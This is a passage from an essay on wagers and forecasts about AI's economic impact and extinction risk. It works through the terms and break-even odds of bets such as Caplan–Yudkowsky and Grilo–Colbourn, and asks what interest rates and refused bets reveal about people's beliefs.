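The economist Tom Cunningham has collected forecasts of AI's economic impact. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes how he divides them into those of "AI insiders" and those of economists and like-minded institutions. Most of the recent forecasts below are for total GDP, which usually grows slightly faster than GDP per person.

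| Source | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues: median in every group surveyed | 2.5% |
| Karger and colleagues: economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% |
| Gad Levanon: average through 2031, without a recession | 3–4% |
| Moll and Imas: a reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years | 4–5% |
| Dario Amodei: what AI could bring | 10–15% |
| Korinek and colleagues: "extreme" scenario | 15% by 2030 |
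| Leopold Aschenbrenner: what the decade ahead could bring | 30% or more |

A threshold of 15% is far above what economists expect. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, even assuming rapid AI progress, economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 is only 1% to 7%. If the other 20% is split evenly between the two ends, they give a 10% chance of growth above 7% in that scenario, and they give the scenario a 14% chance. That implies about a 1.4% chance of rapid progress with growth above 7%, and the bet's threshold is more than twice that growth rate. The comparison is rough, because the bet depends on the best year before 2034 and the survey closed in February 2026, before much of the year's progress in AI. But an economist with these beliefs should think that Moll got very favorable odds.

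The threshold is also hard for the fast-growth side to meet. If total GDP grew by exactly 15%, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, and the population grew by 0.5%, GDP per person would rise by only 14.4%, so the fast-growth side would lose.

Moll's bet also commits him to a weaker claim than his published argument does. Moll and Imas call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. If output per person grew by 12% in 2031, that published claim would be wrong, but Moll would still collect his money in 2034.

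The two sides would learn more if they split the money among growth thresholds of 5%, 8%, 10% and 15%, with separate odds for each, instead of betting it all on 15%. If growth reached 9% in its best year, the fast-growth side would win the lower two bets and lose the upper two. Under the present terms, Moll's side would win everything, just as it would if growth had stayed at 2%.

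## Betting on human extinction

Splitting the stakes among several growth rates would not help a pessimist who expects AI to kill everyone. Such a pessimist can only lose an ordinary bet on extinction, whatever the odds, because if everyone dies, nobody is left to pay or collect.

The usual solution is to reverse the order of payment. The optimist pays at the start, and the pessimist repays a larger sum on an agreed date if people are still alive. A pessimist who is right keeps the money and has some time to use it.

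### The bets people have made

Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed on the best-known bet of this kind in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI" has ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as not having ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Under one of the other terms, Caplan wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control. He would have accepted the same odds on the world ending for any reason, since he couldn't collect if it ended.

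Vasco Grilo had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to think animal welfare was a better cause. In 2024 he looked for someone very worried about AI to bet with, and found Greg Colbourn, who expected artificial general intelligence within five years and put the chance of doom at about 90% if it arrived. Under the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice in January 2028.

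Colbourn has since made a similar bet with Caplan, described in Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The other terms are the same as in Yudkowsky's bet.

Colbourn's March 2025 agreement with a donor who posts as "bruce" defines survival differently. Under bruce (2025), *Legal template for conditional gift deed*, Colbourn owes repayments only if more than a billion people are alive. If a catastrophe left 500 million survivors, he would owe bruce nothing but would still owe Caplan. He would owe Grilo only if the survivors included him or an heir.

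### Break-even probabilities and returns

Suppose the pessimist receives $1 now and must repay *m* dollars, after inflation, in *T* years if people are alive. Let *r* be the real rate at which the pessimist discounts future money, leaving extinction aside, and let *p* be the probability of extinction before the repayment date. The pessimist breaks even when the dollar received equals the expected repayment in today's terms:

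1 = (1 − *p*) × *m* / (1 + *r*)^*T*

which gives

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / *m*

All three bets double the money, so *m* is 2. For a pessimist who does not discount the future, *r* is zero and the break-even probability is 50%, however long the bet lasts. If the discount rate is 5% and the bet lasts 13 years, the break-even probability is 1 − (1.05)^13/2, or about 5.7%.

If the pessimist repays in full, the optimist's yearly return is 2^(1/*T*) − 1. The figures for the last bet are approximate because Caplan says only that he will double his money in less than four years.

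| | Caplan–Yudkowsky | Grilo–Colbourn | Caplan–Colbourn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 years | 3.67 years | Just under 4 years |
| Optimist's real return per year | 5.5% | 20.8% | About 20% |
| Break-even probability, no discounting | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Break-even probability at 5% | 5.7% | 40% | About 40% |
| Break-even probability at 10% | Below zero | 29% | About 29% |

When the break-even probability is below zero, the pessimist should accept the bet even if extinction is impossible, because the bet amounts to a cheap loan. LessWrong's *Bets registry* lists a more extreme case, in which Yudkowsky and another member bet $100 in 2012 against an inflation-adjusted $200 in 2112 on whether life on Earth will still be much as it is now. The side that paid first would earn only 0.7% a year.

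The optimist's calculation uses the same formula, except that *p* has to include every reason for not being paid. In his calculation before signing, Grilo assumed he could otherwise earn 5% a year in shares, which would turn each euro into about €1.20 by the time of repayment. He therefore needed to expect at least 60% of the promised €20,000, and he expected 90%.

### What signing reveals

If both people discount at 5% and care only about the money, then signing the 2017 terms shows that the optimist puts the chance of extinction before 2030 below 5.7% and the pessimist puts it above. It doesn't show how far apart they are, because a pessimist who puts the chance at 6% would sign the same terms as one who puts it at 99%.

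An optimist and a pessimist with different discount rates can both want to make the bet even if they agree about extinction. Suppose the optimist discounts at 3% and the pessimist at 6%. Both could be certain that humanity will survive and still be glad to sign, just as a lender and a borrower are glad to agree on a loan. Caplan called the 2017 bet primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought it highly unlikely that they would go higher, though vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

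The shorter bets are more informative, since few people discount at 20% a year, though Colbourn may be an exception. In the discussion below Grilo's post, he said he expected his risky investments in start-ups and cryptocurrency to more than double by the repayment date if humanity survived. That would make the bet worth taking even with no risk of extinction. He also thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice the amount given in 2028. Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, so by Colbourn's own forecast the chance of extinction before then was a little under 50%. He should therefore have expected to lose a little money, before counting investment returns.

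Grilo's agreement to the bet is also weak evidence of his beliefs. He puts the risk of extinction at about one in ten million per year, yet he expected to lose 10% of the repayment for other reasons, so almost all of the risk he accounted for was that Colbourn would be alive but not pay in full. Someone who trusted Colbourn completely could have given extinction a 39% chance and still taken Grilo's side.

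Yudkowsky warned readers not to infer much from his bet, writing that it did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on whether the AI system AlphaGo would beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and one on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky proposed the new bet, half in jest, to put Caplan's luck on the side of the world's survival.

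A pessimist could reveal more by naming the largest repayment they would promise, which Colbourn never had to do. For a bet of 3.67 years and a discount rate of 5%, a maximum of three times the money implies a chance of extinction of about 60%, and a maximum of ten times implies 88%.

All three bets also combine the question of how soon AI will be able to kill everyone with the question of whether it will. Caplan would win his bet with Yudkowsky if AI merely developed too slowly. An older bet in LessWrong's registry can't be won just because AI is slow. In 2008 a commenter called Unknown paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligence without attending to its safety and the world does not end. Ignoring discounting, Yudkowsky breaks even at a 1% chance of having to pay. However, the bet has no end date, and the two could disagree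 about what counts as attending to safety.

### Is it just a loan?

The economist Scott Sumner asked Caplan in 2017 how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same point about Grilo's bet. He thought Colbourn could borrow 10,000 elsewhere, give it to PauseAI and repay about 15,000 four years later, instead of the 20,000 plus inflation due under the bet.

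Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he could lose his collateral. He also wanted to publicly back his views with money, which a loan would not have achieved. Sumner had allowed for this, saying that if the purpose was for two prominent intellectuals to put predictions on record, "then it's fine."

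The objection is therefore right about the money, at least for people with good credit, but a bet also brings useful publicity that a loan does not. That publicity makes the bet harder to interpret. One commenter under Grilo's post disliked it when people present a bet as a statement of belief but expect to lose money and hope the publicity will make up for it.

Caplan turns the loan argument against pessimists. He says he has never met one who was borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that they obviously would if they took their view seriously. That doesn't follow unless they are nearly certain of an early end. Someone who lives on $40,000 a year and borrows $20,000 at 10% interest to spend this year will owe about $29,300 in four years. If every dollar were worth the same to them, they should borrow if they put the chance of extinction before then above 32%. But if an extra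 dollar is worth less the more they already spend, in inverse proportion, and they have to repay everything from a single year's income, they should borrow only if they put the chance above 69%. Spreading out the repayments would lower that figure, but people who put the chance of extinction at 50% can reasonably avoid debts that would make survival miserable.

Fox points out in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that retirement saving is poor evidence for the same reason. Most people who don't save just don't plan ahead, and a pessimist may save as an ordinary precaution.

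### Keeping the money, spending it or not repaying it

According to others in the discussion of Grilo's bet, Yudkowsky argued there that Colbourn gained nothing if he had to lock up the repayment. Suppose, ignoring inflation, that Colbourn puts €20,000 in a locked account to assure Grilo of repayment. Grilo gives PauseAI €10,000, but Colbourn could have given it the €20,000 himself. If he is sure that everyone will be dead by 2028, the bet halves the good he can do.

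Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years, and planned to keep about half his wealth for that case. If he would have kept the €20,000 in savings anyway, locking it up costs him little, and the bet gives PauseAI money it would not otherwise have had. The objection is much stronger against a pessimist who is 99% sure of extinction and so has little reason to keep savings.

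Other commenters thought money was no use to a doomed person who did not spend it all in time, and the extra pleasure from a last holiday may be small. But Colbourn would gladly repay the money twice over if PauseAI could use it to make extinction even slightly less likely. His reply depends on PauseAI being effective, which is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous.

The optimist's main worry is counterparty risk. Under the 2017 terms, an optimist who discounts at 5% loses on average if the chance of not being paid, for any reason, exceeds 5.7%. In a comment to Caplan, Ted Sanders guessed that the most important question was whether both men or their estates would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it. Another commenter, Sam, suspected that Yudkowsky's credit risk was linked to his belief in doom. Someone who expects the world to end soon has less reason to stay solvent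 or protect their reputation, and might think it right to spend all their money on preventing extinction.

Colbourn rejected that reasoning. He blamed the whole problem on people who damage what everyone shares for short-term gain, and said he valued his reputation more than the stakes. He was also willing to offer a house as security, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court would probably not enforce such a contract. The agreement with bruce is written as a conditional gift because that might be easier to enforce.

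Even with these measures, the two sides' needs conflict, because the optimist is safest if the repayment sits untouched in an account, while the pessimist benefits most from being free to spend everything. The arrangement works best when the pessimist has a steady income or long-term savings and thinks humanity has a substantial chance of surviving. It therefore suits moderate pessimists better than people like Yudkowsky and Soares.

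### Donations, favours and policies as stakes

Donations make the bets easier to accept. Grilo was used to giving away thousands of euros a year, and he trusted Colbourn more because Colbourn's motive was altruistic. Grilo calculated that the bet would produce about $8,700 in extra donations to animal welfare, assuming he would get 90% of the repayment.

Under his agreement with Colbourn, bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US in return for a promise of $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation. If Colbourn pays on time, the real return is about 21% a year, similar to Grilo's. Before the larger sum is due, bruce can see whether Colbourn pays the first instalment.

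But one reader of bruce's post fairly described the arrangement as "more a donation trade" than a wager. Two people who both gave extinction a 5% chance could make the same deal if one thought AI safety needed money urgently and the other was happy to wait for a larger gift to animals. Donations therefore make it easier to reach an agreement but harder to infer anyone's beliefs from it.

People can bet things other than money. *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* considers what someone who expects upheaval soon (the believer) could usefully win from someone who expects it later (the doubter). The believer might pay the doubter now for a two-hour discussion of the question, or for a promise to publicly admit it and give the believer a platform if the doubter later changes their mind. Alternatively, the doubter might give the believer a share of their working time for the next five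 years in return for the same share of the believer's for life. The author recognized that promising a public admission gives the doubter a reason not to change their mind, and that the exchange of working time was probably too much to ask.

Another approach is to bet on a policy that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on building data centres. Suppose a pessimist thinks the moratorium has a 20% chance of passing, and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it passes and a 30% chance if it doesn't. A contract pays $1 if it passes. If money is worthless to the pessimist after extinction, only the worlds with survivors count. The moratorium passes in 18% of all cases and people survive, and it fails in 24% and people survive, so the pessimist should pay up to

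0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24) = 43 cents

An optimist who agrees about the 20% and expects everyone to survive either way should sell at any price above 20 cents. The two could trade at 30 cents, and the pessimist would be paid in a world where money was useful. But an observer who knew only the price could not tell whether the buyer was worried about extinction or just confident about Congress. The bet would also tie up the pessimist's money until the result, and they might otherwise have spent it campaigning for the moratorium.

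Fox suggests betting on milestones, such as a debate in Congress about runaway AI progress or the funding of AI safety research. These are easy to check, but they mostly measure whether an idea is becoming respectable. He also describes Robin Hanson's proposal for a market in tickets to a survival shelter, where ticket prices would rise with fear of an apocalypse. That could work for a nuclear war or a plague, but the tickets would be worthless if the shelter couldn't keep out a hostile superintelligence, or if its guards stopped honouring them.

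### Why a market in extinction fails

Nobody would be alive to collect on a share that pays $1 if humanity dies out, so even a trader who is certain of extinction has no reason to hold it to the end. A low price for such a share is therefore not evidence that extinction is unlikely.

The price of a share that pays $1 if humanity survives until 2030 reveals no more about traders' expectations of extinction than the price of an inflation-free government bond that pays $1 in 2030, because both pay out in the same worlds. A trader who gives survival a 50% chance should mark down both by half, and one who gives it a 99% chance should mark down both by 1%. Either way, one share is worth one bond. More generally, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) prove in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the relative price of two assets paying on the same date does not depend on the chance that money will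 have lost all value by then.

The chance of extinction affects only how much money later is worth compared with money now. A bet on extinction must therefore have a payment now and a payment later, so it will always resemble a loan. This is also a reason to look at the loans that investors already make to governments.

### Inferring the risk from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that either kind of transformative AI should raise real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. If they save less, borrowers have to offer more. In the simplest version of the theory,

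real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual chance of extinction + 2 × expected annual growth in consumption

The 2 is a common assumption about how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Uncertainty about the future has the opposite effect, because it makes people save more.

In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

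Rates are not especially low now. Ten-year US government bonds that protect against inflation yield 2.95% a year above inflation (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). If investors were perfectly patient and expected no growth, the formula would put the annual chance of extinction at 2.95%, or about 25% over ten years. If they expected consumption to grow by 1% a year, the implied chance would fall to 0.95% a year, or about 9% over ten years. Expected growth of 1.5% would account for the whole return. On this simple theory, the typical investor does not share Yudkowsky's view, but might hold a much milder pessimism.

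In the formula, a rise of one percentage point in the annual chance of extinction has the same effect as half a point of extra growth, so it can't be used to tell fear of extinction from hope of a boom. Rates also change for many reasons unrelated to AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports a rise from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November 2026. METR had published its report on accelerating progress at Anthropic on 5 November, but the timing alone doesn't show that the report affected the yield.

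Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Taken at face value, the simple theory implies that the average release lowered investors' expectations of growth, or of an extreme outcome (extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters), by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that would add up to almost three points a year, which Andrews and Farboodi consider surprisingly large.

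They think it more natural to look for other explanations. AI may enrich wealthy people who save most of their gains, which would lower interest rates. It may also make government debt safer by improving public finances. In a model by Caleb Maresca, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. If it is unclear whether AI would raise or lower interest rates, a low rate is weak evidence that investors dismiss transformative AI.

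A pessimist can't easily profit from the market's mistake either. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* argues that a bet on rising interest rates is useful only if other investors notice the danger early enough for the winner to enjoy the money. If most investors remain calm until the last week, the pessimist loses money on the bonds despite being right about AI.

Borrowing to spend now avoids that problem because it doesn't require anyone else to change their mind. Chow and colleagues suggest that if markets are wrong, philanthropists could borrow while rates are low and do good immediately. Few can borrow as cheaply as the US government, but a foundation that could borrow at 5% or 6% above inflation would have no financial reason to accept Caplan's latest terms, which would cost it about 20%.

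## Why few bets are offered and accepted

Many offers to bet on AI have stalled for reasons unrelated to interest rates. Some people never replied, and others wanted to bet but couldn't agree on what to bet on, whom to bet with, or how to guarantee payment.

### Offers that stalled

In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that artificial general intelligence would most likely arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus, a scientist who has long criticised AI hype, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis drew up five tests: following a film, following a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI had to pass at least three for Musk to win. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that supporters raised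 the pool to $500,000 within days. Kevin Kelly, who co-founded the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on his website, but Musk did not reply.

In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million that it would not, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Musk again did not reply, but this time Marcus wrote that he wouldn't have taken the bet in Musk's place either. To win, Marcus only had to find one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. Musk's silence is therefore weak evidence of how fast he expected AI to improve. The 2022 terms explain his earlier silence less well, because Musk would have won even if AI had failed two of the five tests.

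For about a year before his bet with Vasco Grilo, Greg Colbourn had a standing offer on X to take money immediately and repay double in five years, for sums of up to $250,000. He said it had attracted one taker, for about $30. More people came forward in the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, including one willing to bet six figures, but Colbourn found it hard to guarantee that he would repay them. He had also hoped to bet against an "e/acc", someone who wants to speed AI up and dismisses the danger. Most of those who came forward instead belonged to the effective altruism movement, where many people already take AI risk seriously.

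Caplan, who dismisses the danger, would have been a suitable person for Colbourn to bet against. Colbourn said in 2024 that he had tried to interest Caplan in a bet without success, but Caplan wrote in 2026 that nobody since Yudkowsky had tried to make the same bet with him. Perhaps Colbourn's message never reached him. The two eventually agreed on a bet with a stake of $250, a thousandth of Colbourn's maximum.

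In January 2025, Grilo offered people who expect superintelligence soon an even bet of $10,000, adjusted for inflation (*Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*). He would pay if a question on the forecasting site Metaculus resolved by the end of 2028 in a way that showed superintelligent AI existed. Otherwise, the other person would pay him in January 2029. He messaged several prominent people who worry about AI, but reported "no success so far".

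Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to bet but struggled to find something to bet on. Christiano expects AI to transform the world fairly gradually, while Yudkowsky expects a more abrupt change. In late 2021 they spent much of a long written debate looking for an earlier event on which their predictions differed. The market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes a February 2022 note by Christiano on the disagreement they found. He gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%.

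### Too little to bet on

The participants in the July 2025 workshop had the same difficulty as Christiano and Yudkowsky. Even when opponents do find a difference, it may be too small to make a bet worthwhile. Suppose Christiano's probability of a gold medal was exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's exactly 16%, and Yudkowsky paid Christiano 12 cents for a contract that would pay $1 if the medal was won. Each would expect to gain 4 cents. To expect a gain of $100 each, they would have to trade 2,500 contracts, with Yudkowsky risking $300 and Christiano $2,200.

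Christiano also felt he could give probabilities for a much wider range of questions than Yudkowsky, who tended to say the future is hard to predict. Yudkowsky's confidence comes from regularities he expects to hold in almost any future. If he rejects a scenario because it violates one of them, his opponent may think he is only pointing out that every detailed scenario is improbable. They can argue for a long time without finding an event to bet on.

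AI Futures Project asked sceptics of *AI 2027* to propose bets, and many did. The team accepted some, including an even $100 bet on whether AI would reach the team's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. However, the team worried that most proposals depended on the same question, whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. Ten $1,000 bets on that question are almost as risky as a single $10,000 bet, because the team would probably win or lose them all.

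### Money locked up for years

People can disagree widely and still have no bet that benefits both of them. Suppose a believer gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and a doubter gives it 30%. They put a total of $100 into an account that pays no interest, and the winner takes it all after ten years. The believer expects to receive $60 and the doubter expects $70, a total of $130. But if they could earn 5% a year elsewhere, their $100 would grow to about $163. However they divide the stakes, at least one of them would expect to do better by investing the money.

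In general, if both care only about their expected winnings, a bet of this kind can benefit both sides only if

believer's probability − doubter's probability > (1 + *r*)^*T* − 1

where *r* is the yearly return they give up and *T* is the number of years. At 5%, they need to disagree by 10 percentage points for a two-year bet, 28 points for a five-year bet and 63 points for a ten-year bet. Over 15 years, the required gap is 108 points, so even someone who was certain of the event couldn't make a worthwhile bet with someone who was certain it would not happen.

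MacAskill and Moll avoided this problem in their growth bet by not setting any money aside, but that requires trust. Colbourn also wanted people to rely on his reputation, but he could not expect strangers to take his word. An escrow agent would have to be trustworthy too, and would tie up money that he preferred to keep in cryptocurrency. A smart contract (a program that releases cryptocurrency when set conditions are met) would have to hold far more cryptocurrency than he owed in case its price crashed.

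### Stakes that are too small or too large

Wadhwa and Marcus conceded that half a million dollars was "chump change" for Musk. He had a fortune of about $1 trillion by July 2026, so even $10 million would be like a dollar to someone with $100,000. Musk could have accepted the bet even if he didn't believe his prediction, and his reason for ignoring it need not have been the money.

Other people can't afford stakes large enough to attract attention. Samo Burja said on a podcast that AGI would not arrive within five years. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Nathan Helm-Burger offered to bet $1,000 against Burja's $100 that it would. Helm-Burger could not risk more because he had left a well-paid job as a machine learning engineer three years earlier to work on AI safety. He made up for the small stake by offering odds of 10 to 1. He would need to be more than 91% sure of winning to expect a profit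 at those odds, so his offer is better evidence of what he believes than an even bet of $10,000 would be.

### An opponent who knows more

An offer open to everyone is most attractive to people with inside information. Suppose a doubter thinks an event is 20% likely and offers to bet against it at even odds. If a stranger is four times as likely to accept when the event is going to happen as when it isn't, an acceptance should raise the doubter's estimate to 50%. The doubter should no longer want the bet.

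People may refuse a bet because they worry that the other side has inside information. None of the people above gave this reason, but the worry is realistic in AI, where companies keep much of the best evidence private. Rocket Drew, a reporter at The Information, describes companies scrambling to stop employees from using confidential information on betting sites. Bets on the release of one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million.

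### Drafting and judging

Grilo used a definition from Metaculus to avoid drafting his own. A reader pointed out that the Metaculus question was about the time between "weak" AGI and superintelligence, so it might never be resolved if Metaculus couldn't decide when weak AGI had arrived, even if superintelligence existed. Grilo replied that nobody would owe anything in that case. That is fair to both sides, but it makes the bet less attractive to someone confident of winning.

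Judging errors are especially serious for people with extreme views. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 0.05% chance of arriving by the deadline, and there is a 1% chance that a judge will wrongly rule that it has arrived. The sceptic's chance of losing is then about 1.05%, 21 times the chance of AGI itself. Odds that would be generous if the judge were certain to rule correctly could therefore be terrible for the sceptic.

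### Reputation, morals and the law

A well-known person has more to lose from a public bet than an unknown person does. Marcus's challenge to Musk brought his newsletter nearly 10,000 views within a couple of hours, and a reply from Musk would probably have brought many more. Musk would have gained little by winning and could have lost an argument in front of a large audience.

Some people also consider betting improper. When Nate Silver offered to bet on his election forecast in 2012, the New York Times' public editor called the offer inappropriate for a Times journalist, and the paper's standards editor said he did not want it to become newsroom practice. Tabarrok complained that the public editor had treated betting as unseemly without giving an argument. But one argument against such bets is that readers may wonder whether a reporter with money on a result will cover it fairly.

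The law is another obstacle. A court might not enforce Colbourn's bet, and a commenter warned him that using his house as security might make the bet subject to mortgage rules. *Invitation for bets* offers to bet against AGI arriving within five to ten years, but only for small sums that go to the winner's chosen charity, because the practical and legal problems would otherwise be too large.

### Does refusing to bet reveal weak belief?

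Tabarrok's description of a bet as "a tax on bullshit" implies that people who refuse to bet may not believe what they say. Caplan is harsher in Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), where he calls intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". Grilo thinks people have most likely turned down his offer because they don't believe in short timelines.

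People have made the same accusation when the believer does offer a bet. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog had given 60% odds to something like the growth depicted in *AI 2027*. When a critic challenged him to bet, he offered to bet that US GDP would grow by at least 10% in at least one of the next 15 years. The critic found this absurdly timid, since AI transforms research before the end of 2027 in the scenario. The critic said the blogger must be wildly risk averse, insincere, or leaving out qualifications.

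The explanation turned out to lie largely in the bet's detailed terms. The blogger said he put the chance of such growth by 2029 below 50%, and he was willing to consider other measures, such as growth above the previous peak. His first offer was bad for the critic because it gave the blogger 15 chances to win, but it did not show that he thought an early explosion unlikely. The challenge was still useful because it got him to give a probability and a date without either of them risking any money.

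Risk aversion is a good reason to refuse some bets. Someone who is 60% sure of winning Grilo's bet expects to gain $2,000. But if they have $25,000 in savings and value an extra dollar in inverse proportion to their wealth, they should narrowly refuse, because losing $10,000 would hurt much more than winning $10,000 would help. They should still accept a $5,000 bet at the same odds, so risk aversion doesn't justify refusing bets of every size.

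Whether a person takes a bet also depends on their other risks. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) explains that it is a mistake to judge the risk of one investment apart from the rest of a person's portfolio. An engineer whose salary and savings depend on an AI boom might sensibly bet against the boom as insurance, even while thinking it likely. Anyone who inferred the engineer's beliefs from that bet would wrongly conclude that the engineer thought a boom unlikely.

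The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people's investment portfolios are their real bets. As Econlib reports, Caplan answered that a portfolio reflects views on only a narrow range of questions and bundles those views together. Caplan is right about AI at least, since optimists and pessimists can both have reason to own Nvidia shares.

Cowen, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Suspecting Truth-Hiders*, also objects that science, business and journalism have long succeeded mostly without small personal bets, and that people who demand them want to see their opponents humbled. The economist Robin Hanson replied that existing institutions tolerate a lot of hypocrisy. Cowen's examples are also less reassuring for long-run claims about AI, because a scientist can repeat an experiment and a business can go bankrupt, but nobody gets comparable feedback on a forecast of catastrophe in 2050.

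The most serious objection to Grilo's inference is that money may be nearly useless to the winner. One reader compared his offer to a bet on whether the government will announce that a nuclear war has begun. Even if you thought this 60% likely, you wouldn't care about receiving $10,000 moments after the announcement. The reader thought that by the time Metaculus recognised superintelligence, people would already have made most of the important decisions about AI safety. Grilo preferred to compare that moment to the Cuban missile crisis, when people could still do a lot to prevent a disaster.

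Grilo also offered to move the deadline to make up for the risk of him not paying. If the other person has a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of being paid if they do, they expect to gain 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08, or 8% of the stake. But if a dollar is also only half as useful after superintelligence arrives, they need at least a 71% chance of winning to break even. Another reader, Vojta, expected to be dead if he won. He would only start to consider a bet in which he received $10,000 immediately and repaid $15,000 if he was still alive in 2029.

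Refusing a bet is therefore usually weak evidence of bluffing. If 90% of bluffers and 80% of sincere believers would ignore a stranger's offer, then the likelihood ratio in favour of bluffing is only about 1.1 to 1 when someone ignores it. Someone who claims to be confident would reveal more by refusing to name any odds, stake or date at which they would bet, and also refusing to give a probability.

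### Ways to make betting easier

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Betting reputation instead of money | Locked-up money, unaffordable stakes, legal problems | Losers may deny that they lost |
| Escrow | The risk of not being paid | Locked-up money, unless the account invests it |
| Charity stakes | Moral objections and some of the distrust | Donors may have other reasons to agree |
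| Pooled markets | Finding an opponent and negotiating odds | Insiders, and winnings that come too late to be useful |
| Neutral judges | Distrust and unclear wording | Mistaken rulings |

If escrow accounts held shares in an index fund, the stakes would grow at about the rate the bettors could earn elsewhere, so a ten-year bet would make sense even between people who disagreed much less. The donor bruce suggests setting repayments in shares instead of cash, although this might affect whether a court would enforce them. Escrow still doesn't suit pessimists like Colbourn, who want to spend the money before the danger arrives.

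Pooled markets pay more than ordinary even bets for correct ideas that few others believe. For this reason, a contributor to Overcoming Bias who opposed betting by intellectuals still thought markets less harmful than even bets. Someone who buys a $1 share at 12 cents and is right gets back more than eight times the stake, while an even bet only doubles it. Traders can also sell early if the price moves in their favour. But a market that pays no interest ties up money as an escrow account does. A share that is certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth only about 61 cents today to someone who can earn 5% elsewhere, so its price would make the event look far less likely than it is.

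Markets also need events that are easy to verify, which may not be the events people disagree about. According to Drew, the two biggest betting sites, Kalshi and Polymarket, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI. OpenAI's executives decide what to announce, so a trader has to predict their public relations strategy as well as the technology.

Bettors can name a judge for vaguer questions that no official statistic could settle. Jan Kulveit bet the *AI 2027* team that their scenario would be less accurate than an earlier one by Daniel Kokotajlo. Kulveit will pay $800 if he loses and receive $100 if he wins. The judges will come from a list that includes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the three best AI systems at the time. The team joked in a post that they were giving money away to Kulveit even at those odds, which implies that the post's author gave the new scenario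 less than a one-in-nine chance of being as accurate as the old one.

None of these remedies makes money useful to someone who expects it to become worthless. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 the economist Daron Acemoglu proposed a test of that belief, challenging Musk to pledge his whole fortune to charity by 2036 if he thought money would no longer matter by then. The pledge would cost Musk nothing if he was right and about $1 trillion if he was wrong. Musk replied that he was "actually going to do something along these lines", but gave no terms. Signing a binding pledge would be much better evidence of his belief than this reply, though he might also sign because he wanted to give the money away.

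The *AI 2027* team also pays critics directly. Its website offers $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for convincing the team to change an important forecast enough that it would have written a substantially different scenario. Critics don't have to risk money or wait years to be paid, but they have to persuade the team that it was wrong.

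## Settling bets: who won, who paid and what was learned

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky eventually found a question to bet on, but they staked credit for being right instead of money. More than three years before the result, Christiano also wrote down how far he would change his mind if he lost, whereas most people who bet on AI promise only to pay.

### The olympiad bet

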